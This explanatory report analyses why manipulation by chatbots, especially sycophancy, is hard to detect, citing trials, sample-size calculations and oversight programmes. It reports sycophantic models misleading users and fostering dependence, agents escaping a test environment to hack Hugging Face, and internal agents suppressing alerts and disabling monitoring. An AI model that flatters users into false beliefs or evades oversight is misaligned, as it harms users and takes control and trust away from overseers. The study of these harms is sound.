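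The staff who use an internal model are few and similar. Many have similar training, work towards the same launch and may own shares in the company. If they use the model all day and it is usually right, they may also stop checking it. Extra reviewers protect a company only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers would catch an error half the time. If they work independently, all five miss it 1 time in 32. If they all read the same model's summary of the evidence and accept or reject it together, they miss it half the time, as a single reviewer would, and indirect harm is 16 times as large.

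A company could test for this by having staff judge some evidence with the model's help and some without it. Suppose 50 people each rate, on a 100-point scale, how strongly one set of results supports a model's safety, half with the model's help and half without. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the company would reliably detect only an average difference of at least about 16 points. It might miss the 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. But if each person rated 20 sets of results, ten with the model and ten without, the company could detect a difference of about 3.5 points, provided the ratings were reasonably independent. It would also need to know which ratings were right, because a model that raised everyone's confidence might only have helped them understand strong evidence.

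Companies may still overlook problems in their own logs. thezvi points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, three of which led to hacks of real websites, and that Anthropic noticed this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review. These were tests, not conversations with staff, but a hacked website is much easier to recognise than an overconfident reading of an experiment.

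Outsiders have even less chance to notice, because they normally don't see the model or the conversations. METR's investigation of Anthropic was a partial exception. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, according to thezvi.

Apollo Research proposes that companies set up a team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it. It also recommends sharing test results and safety documents with selected outsiders before internal use begins, and notes that some existing laws could already be interpreted to cover such use. These proposals mainly address loss of control over AI and the concentration of power. Internal safeguards may also be weaker than those on public models. Such a board could also ask who had used the model to interpret the safety evidence, and have someone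 who had not used it check the original data.

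## Which manipulation harms does broad deployment also fail to reveal?

Outsiders can examine a public model more easily than an internal one, but some harms stay hidden even then. Suppose a popular chatbot makes people slightly less willing to apologise after a quarrel. A few more friendships end, and the former friends blame each other, not the chatbot. A slow, diffuse harm like this can go unnoticed among a billion users because the effect on each person is small and people like the replies that cause it. Monitors who read one conversation at a time can miss it because it builds up over months without a single striking incident. There is also no unexposed group left for comparison.

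### Users prefer the replies that mislead them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (preprint October 2025, published in *Science* in March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in a dispute. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now old, so current models may do better.

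The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US. In two, people imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones.

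| Experiment | Participants | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 percent higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

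A company that relies on ratings, trust or repeat visits would therefore conclude that the sycophantic model was better. OpenAI made that mistake in April 2025 by relying on an A/B test, and Claude users also gave above-average ratings to potentially distorting conversations. Letting people choose between models may not help. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

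The experiments on disputes probably overstate the effect of flattery alone. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. In an experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones. After one conversation, the flattered participants were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the result is a reason for caution.

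It is also unclear how much of the drop in willingness to apologise was harmful. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The ratings measured intentions, and people who say they will apologise don't always do it.

### Small effects on ordinary people

The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 adults chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

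At the end, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (d = 0.20), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group has a 56 percent chance of being less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

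Nobody could recognise an effect of this size in their own life. A therapist with 30 clients couldn't either, because in any month some people become less satisfied with their friends for other reasons. Studying only vulnerable users wouldn't make the effect easier to find, because the effects on the trial's main measures were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice.

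Small shifts can still affect many people. Suppose 10 percent of people are seriously dissatisfied with their social lives. If a chatbot lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, the share rises to about 10.9 percent. Among 100 million users, that is about 900,000 more seriously dissatisfied people.

It is uncertain whether chatbots cause even this small shift, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, one of many in the trial. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by other people, and scored the same for intellectual humility. The clearest other change was in whom they would ask for advice. They still preferred close friends and family to the chatbot, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. That could become harmful if they stopped asking friends who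 would disagree with them, but three weeks is too short to show whether they would.

### Monitors that read one conversation at a time

A transcript usually ends before the user acts on the model's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and the share was 60 percent even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice did not improve their wellbeing. Someone monitoring the transcripts could have judged the quality of the advice, but would have needed the follow-up to learn whether anyone was better off.

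Some effects also require repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship with the user. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

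By contrast, participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers counted 23 percent of participants as increasingly wanting the model while liking it less. That share alone means little, because random changes in two independent ratings would put about a quarter of people in this group. But about one more person in every 23 showed the pattern with the relationship-seeking versions, and about one more in every 11 did when people also discussed emotional topics.

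Every message in these conversations may be unobjectionable on its own. A short test would also measure the model's appeal at its peak. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

False beliefs can build up in the same gradual way. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, use a mathematical model to show how a chatbot that agrees with users could mislead even a perfectly logical one. The user wants to know whether a statement is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and starts out 50 percent sure. In the model, the statement is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

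1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their confidence. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth and a 40 percent chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
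4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should change a probability.

Since a fact is 1.5 times as likely to support the truth as the falsehood, each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds becomes 99 percent sure of the falsehood after receiving 12 more misleading replies than correct ones. The researchers call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. In simulations of 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users ended in one, because the chatbot confirmed whichever opinion they stated first. The rate was measurably higher even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic.

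Spirals also occurred when the chatbot reported only true facts. If a user states the false opinion, this chatbot can support it whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which happens 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would report a misleading fact 40 percent of the time. If the chatbot always selects facts this way, its next reply is more likely to strengthen than weaken the false belief of a user who is more than about 71 percent sure of it. A user can reach that point after seeing three more misleading facts than facts that point to the truth. A fact-checker who read the whole transcript would find no errors. To detect the bias, a monitor would have to know which facts the chatbot had left out of many replies.

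The users in these simulations reason perfectly but wrongly assume the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimate how sycophantic theirs is. These users fell into spirals much less often, but at some levels of sycophancy they still did so more often than they would with an impartial chatbot. The truthful chatbot misled them more effectively than the inventive one, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

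The rate for informed users cannot be high on average. If a user starts at even odds and has accurate expectations about how sycophantic chatbots tend to be, probability theory limits the chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of a falsehood to about 1 in 99. That could still be many people if hundreds of millions used the chatbot this way.

The simulations show that flattery can cause delusions in this way, but not how often it does. The researchers chose plausible numbers rather than estimating them from real conversations. The simulated users have no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult, any of which could supply the missing facts. Real people are also less logical and often start with much firmer opinions, which can protect them if those opinions are right but make matters worse if they are wrong.

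### The loss of a comparison group

The ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows how hard it is to interpret changes when everyone has used a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 981 people who used GPT-4o for 28 days and were told to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

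By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes. The trial therefore doesn't support a developer who sees only the fall in loneliness and advertises it as a benefit, or a critic who sees only the fall in socialising and calls it a harm.

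The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, so comparisons between the types are more informative. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than choosing topics freely. These comparisons are still imperfect because people talked for longer with the voices than by text, and adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment.

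The heaviest users still had worse outcomes after the researchers adjusted for how people were doing at the start. That doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since someone who lost a friend in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Surveys of the public have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less human interaction, but that alone doesn't establish which caused the other.

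A very large deployment doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a company surveys a million users before and after it releases a new model, and average loneliness rises by 0.05 standard deviations. Chance alone would rarely produce a change larger than about 0.003, so the company can be almost certain that its users became lonelier. It still can't tell whether the cause was the model, the winter or an economic downturn. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these causes.

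The company could compare its users with people who have never used a chatbot, but in a country where most people use one, those who don't are unusual. They may be older, poorer or more suspicious of technology, and any of these could affect their loneliness. If the company instead compared users with people from ten years ago, it couldn't easily separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that changed in that time. Once access is universal, researchers can still compare one model with another, but they have few good ways to measure the effect of using chatbots at all.

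### How many people would a trial need?

A trial can detect a small average effect if it assigns people at random, follows them over time and measures the outcome that matters. With n people in each of two groups, chance makes the difference between the group averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. As in the earlier calculation for failure rates, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference requires it to be about 2.8 times as large as this variation:

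d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 16/d².

| Difference (d) | People needed in each group | Chance that a random exposed person is worse off than a random unexposed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 180 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 400 | 56% |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 51% |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 50.6% |

A trial with 12,800 people could therefore detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which would be too small for any of them to notice. The trial records how the same people are doing months later and compares them with similar people who did not use the model, which a log of a billion unlinked conversations can't do.

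Trials so far have been smaller. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people in each of three groups to detect a difference of 0.30. That is about twice the number of people in the table, because they wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference and used a stricter standard to account for testing many outcomes. In the end, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed, and it mattered more than whether the chatbot had personal information about them.

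The next table applies the formula to longer trials, assuming equal groups. Two of these trials have not come up yet. In one, researchers gave students at three US institutions a wellbeing app called Flourish, which includes an AI coach (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026). The trial ran for six weeks with 486 students, according to Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025). The other trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days.

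| Trial | Length | Groups compared | People per group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Voice and text | 327 | 0.22 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophantic and neutral AI | 341 | 0.22 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking and cold AI | 811 | 0.14 |
| Flourish | 6 weeks | App and waiting list | 243 | 0.26 |
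| AI companion | 3 weeks | Companion and word games | 92 | 0.42 |

Researchers can improve on the figures in the last column by measuring people before the trial and adjusting for their starting scores. If the correlation between scores before and after is r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, a trial needs about 580 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1, and about 2,300 to detect 0.05.

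This adjustment made Kirk and colleagues' null results quite informative. They found no difference in emotional health between people who used relationship-seeking models and people who used cold ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The interval for social health was −0.02 to 0.10. On average, a month with a warm model was very unlikely to have made people's emotional health much worse than a month with a cold one. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers also recruited 1,506 people who used the model only once, but did not assign people to that group at random, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

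Some findings remain uncertain after the adjustment. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness differed between the voice and text groups by only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Even with very stable scores, reliably detecting a difference that small would take well over 1,000 people per group. The trial had about a third of that, so another team should repeat it before anyone bases a product decision on the result.

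Null results from a month of use also don't rule out harm over a year. A monthly decline of 0.03 standard deviations in emotional health is within the interval that Kirk and colleagues found. At that pace, the decline would reach 0.36 standard deviations after a year. Nothing shows that such a decline occurs, and people may just as well get used to a model, as they did to the appeal of the warm versions. Four weeks after the word-game trial ended, participants had found the games more habit-forming than the AI companion.

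A longer trial needs far fewer people if a harm does accumulate. For example, if a model lowers satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the difference after three months is 0.03, and a trial needs about 17,800 people per group to detect it. After a year the difference is 0.12, and about 1,100 people per group are enough. At the $20 an hour that participants in *Tailored to you* received, three half-hour surveys of 12,800 people would cost about $384,000, not counting staff, a modest amount for an AI company.

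### Can restricted access preserve a comparison group?

A restricted release leaves many people without the new model, which could help researchers if the developer chose the users at random. Suppose 12,800 members of the public ask for early access. The developer admits half of them by lottery now and the rest after a year, and asks everyone the same questions at the start, after six months and just before the second group joins. Any consistent difference between the groups is then probably due to the model. The Flourish trial used a small version of this design, with a waiting list as the comparison group.

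Current restrictions don't assign access at random. Anthropic chose its Mythos Preview partners because they maintained important software, so comparing them with excluded people would mostly compare engineers with everyone else. OpenAI planned to admit more customers to GPT-6 Cyber over several weeks, which would stagger access but not randomize it. A few weeks is also too short for a slow harm to develop. Without random assignment and surveys, a restriction leaves the public unexposed, but nobody studies them.

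Even a lottery can understate the effect, because some winners won't use the model and some people on the waiting list will use a similar one from another company. If 60 percent of winners become regular users and 20 percent of the waiting list finds an equivalent, the groups differ in exposure by only 40 percentage points. The measured effect is then 40 percent of the real one, and the trial needs 6.25 times as many people. Detecting a real difference of 0.1 would take 10,000 people per group instead of 1,600.

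Most people on the waiting list will also keep using an older chatbot, so the trial will show whether the new model is worse than the old one. A developer needs that comparison before a release, but it can't show how chatbots affect people in general. Measuring that would require some participants to give up chatbots for months, and people willing to do that may not be typical. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group that received no chatbot from them, but this is easier to arrange for three weeks than for a year.

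People who drop out can also distort the results. If those who become most attached to the model stop answering surveys, users will look healthier overall than they are. In the three-week trial, about 16 percent of people with a chatbot did not complete all their sessions, and 10 percent of the group without one did not complete the surveys. Over a year, the losses would probably be larger.

A lottery among individuals also misses harm to the people around them. If a model makes users less willing to apologise, their friends suffer too, and some of those friends may be on the waiting list. People with access and people on the waiting list then both become less satisfied, so the difference between the two groups understates the harm. The developer could instead offer access to whole universities or towns at random, but this takes more participants because people in the same place resemble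 each other. With 100 people at each university and a correlation of 0.02 between their scores, the trial needs about three times as many people as a lottery among individuals.

Advocates of broad deployment can use random assignment as well. A company with hundreds of millions of users could give a more candid version of its model to a few thousand of them for a year, with their consent, and compare their friendships and wellbeing with those of people who kept the standard version. This would measure the effect of flattery without restricting anyone's access, but it would not measure effects that both versions share. The company would have to decide in advance that a decline in wellbeing counts against a version, even if users rate that version higher.

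## Who finds the failures, and are they then fixed?

Wide use helps to correct a model only if someone notices a failure, the developer learns of it, and the developer fixes it. If each of these steps succeeds 70% of the time, the developer fixes only about a third of failures.

OpenAI has argued for wide use of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say the future is safer if many people can help society withstand and adapt to AI. They compare this to road safety, which improved through better roads and seat-belt laws while people kept driving. But police and hospitals record car crashes, while nobody keeps a similar record of when a chatbot talks a user out of apologising to a friend.

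### Complaints, journalists, clinicians and courts

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, lists the ways OpenAI may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform. The list doesn't name clinicians or outside researchers, though either could use an external reporting form. The table is a rough assessment of how each channel changes as access narrows.

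| Channel | Public model | Partner programme | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Many, but few about flattery that users enjoy | Few, mostly about technical work | Staff can complain, but only inside the company |
| Journalists | Can try the model and interview its users | Need partners who will talk | Need leaks or outside victims |
| Clinicians | Treat some of its users | Treat very few of its users | Treat hardly any of its users |
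| Courts | Can hear claims from users and states | Can hear claims if harm occurs | Can hear claims, usually if harm reaches outsiders |
| Outside researchers | Can question the model but see few real conversations | Need permission | Need permission |
| Developer's monitoring | Covers many conversations, within privacy limits | Covers fewer, and may leave out business customers | Can cover nearly all use |

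Journalists can still uncover some failures when access to a model is restricted. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents involving its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) only after others had made them public. In one case, Reuters found that agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and that OpenAI officials had known about it but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Outsiders could discover such incidents because the agents had left traces on other people's computers. If a model persuades an employee that a weak result is strong, the only traces are in the company's own logs.

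Clinicians can learn what happened to a patient after a chatbot conversation, which developers and journalists cannot see in a transcript. But each clinician sees only a few cases and may not ask about chatbots at all. Many of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in OpenAI's own network instead write ideal answers or rate ChatGPT's replies, so they do not learn what happened to the user.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents nobody else could get. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its internal testing, when at least eight states were already suing the company over harm to chatbot users. California's case concerns a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. CBS News' *California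 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models involved had not been released. The attorney general called the attack one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

A court can therefore examine a model that the public has never used. But the attack on Hugging Face had an obvious victim, whereas someone whom a model has flattered may never learn that they have a claim. Lawsuits are also slow and favour severe cases with a clear sequence of events, so people are unlikely to sue over a slight fall in satisfaction with their friends.

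### Searching for conversations that go badly

Developers need not wait for complaints. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method OpenAI developed to find failures that nobody had thought to test for:

1. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls an AI judge, reads past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and looks for signs that the user's mood got worse.
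2. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and supports its diagnosis with quotations.
3. Models group and summarise similar cases to reveal patterns.

In one case, a user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows of data. In another, ChatGPT replied that it would work in the background, and the user waited for hours before it replied that it couldn't. In a third, it polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which the judge recognised as a possible romance scam. The judge examined that conversation only because the user's drafts sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

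Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour. Searching them is therefore more productive than searching a random sample, but most violations may still be in other conversations. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2 percent of these contain a violation, compared with 1 percent of the others. Searching only the conversations where mood worsened would cover 200 violations and miss 900.

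Like the other methods based on users' displeasure, this one tends to miss flattery, and it could find less of it than reading conversations at random would. Suppose mood worsens in 10 percent of ordinary conversations but in only 2 percent of those in which the model flatters the user. Flattery would then be about five times rarer among the flagged conversations than among all conversations. These numbers are invented, but users do tend to rate flattering replies highly.

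Sheahan reports that the judges also found problems users seemed not to have noticed. But a judge looked only after the user had become unhappy about something.

OpenAI checked the method by comparing models, without telling the judges which faults to expect. The judges found that GPT-5's faults were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve tone, which matched public complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. A company that acted on this finding alone might make its next model more flattering. But the judges also found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements and responded better to signs of distress, so the method doesn't simply reward warmth.

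As a judge on OpenAI's test set, GPT-5 was better than two older models at finding real faults without raising false alarms. But even a perfect judge would miss flattery in conversations that the search had skipped.

A developer could run the same search on partners' or employees' conversations if it had permission to read them. But an engineer's mood probably depends mostly on whether the code works, so the search would find little flattery. Internal monitoring can also fail in ways that public monitoring rarely does. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI had found internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, a finding California cites in its complaint.

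OpenAI has since put considerable resources into internal monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes close monitoring among its controls on internal deployment. A company with the resources for this could also check its employees' conversations for flattery if it chose to.

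### The October 2025 repairs

Wide use has led to fixes. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It also directed some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI claimed that answers that did not fully meet its standards fell by 65 to 80 percent, and published three kinds of evidence.

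| Kind of conversation | Estimated fall in substandard answers in actual use | Fall in undesired answers, as judged by clinicians | Answers meeting OpenAI's standards in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | from 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | from 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 answers) | from 50% to 97% |

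The estimates for actual use and the automated tests compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI produced all three sets of figures. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, then used them both to train the model and to measure the results. If a guide overlooks some kind of harm, the model may learn to cause that harm without losing points.

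The clinicians provide a partial check, since they could object to an answer that an automated grader accepted. They saw smaller improvements in all three areas, even though they compared against an older and notably sycophantic model. That may be because they rated deliberately difficult conversations, so their figures don't refute the larger ones. OpenAI recruited these clinicians, though it calls them independent.

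Early discovery through public use is worth much less if the repair is less effective. The earlier comparison between immediate release and a 90-day restriction assumed that the repair removes 65 percent of the harm. If it removes only 39 percent, immediate release exposes the public to the equivalent of 246 days of the original harm over a year, instead of 167. Restricting access first reduces that to 168 days if the same 39 percent repair follows, but the total is 275 days if the flaw is missed during the restriction.

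The update may also have made the model invent answers more often. OpenAI found that the rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent on a test of short factual questions.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have checked the claimed reductions. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o, which is consistent with those reductions, but the results don't isolate the effect of the October update. Georgetown Law had already asked in July 2025 what tests OpenAI used to confirm that its April fixes worked, and how it told users that they had received unsuitable answers.

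Repairs can also wear off as new models replace old ones. OpenAI's deployment study found that answers encouraging emotional reliance became about 2.5 times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If an 80 percent reduction had lasted until GPT-5.2, a rise of that size would bring the rate back to half its original level. The 80 percent and 2.5-times figures were measured with different methods, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a developer has to keep measuring after a repair.

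### Risk that builds up over time

A later update partly addressed a problem with monitors that read one conversation at a time, which can miss warning signs spread across several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. If someone describes suicidal thoughts one day and asks an apparently harmless question about medication the next, the note could help ChatGPT recognise the danger.

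OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, they improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others.

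OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is hard to judge from these percentages how much danger remains. A rise in safe responses from 40 to 60 percent of cases would be a 50 percent improvement and would cut unsafe responses by a third. A rise from 60 to 90 percent would also be a 50 percent improvement, but it would cut unsafe responses by three-quarters.

The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some probably contain errors. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. That suggests the notes do little damage to everyday use, but it doesn't show whether they prevent harm.

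The May update covers suicide, self-harm and violence towards others. It doesn't cover a user who gradually stops asking friends for advice, or who becomes a little more confident in a false belief each week. OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention emotional dependence.

Developers have so far concentrated on repairing harms that clinicians, journalists or distressed users can recognise. If a developer keeps fixing the flattery that people object to, the flattery that remains will increasingly be the kind they like. Georgetown Law likewise cites experts who warn that models may develop sycophancy that is harder to detect.

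### What outside researchers can see

Researchers can ask a public model anything and publish the answers, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11 models. They normally can't see how often real users get similar answers, or what the company changed in training. Anthropic and OpenAI produced the largest studies of actual conversations with Claude and ChatGPT because they hold the records. The companies have good reason not to share private conversations freely, but this means outsiders can't check most published failure rates. With a restricted model, outsiders need permission even to ask questions.

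When developers invite outsiders to test their models, manipulation is rarely the main subject. OpenAI's account of GPT-5's external testing lists assessments of autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Developers provided METR with their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

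In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

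Transluce's assignment is more closely related to manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to at least one internal-only model, selected tests, and many transcripts from training and evaluation. They could use those transcripts to judge whether a test for manipulation is any good. The agreed access doesn't include users' conversations, so Transluce would need further permission to compare the tests with actual use.

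OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused, so the public may learn that the findings have gaps without learning what is missing.

Critics say the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees discussed their worries about sycophancy in a Slack channel before the April 2025 update,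 so an assessor with this access might have missed the best warning. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet the promise. Assessors also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator said the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident.

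### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety rules

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs severe risks, treated persuasion as a risk to assess before release. It was one of four categories that OpenAI tracked on a scale from low to critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed it. Risks in the tracked categories now have to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Several of these conditions would be hard for a slow, diffuse harm to meet.

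OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures are mostly aimed at people who use a model to manipulate others. Only the Model Spec, which has a rule against sycophancy, clearly applies when the model manipulates its own user.

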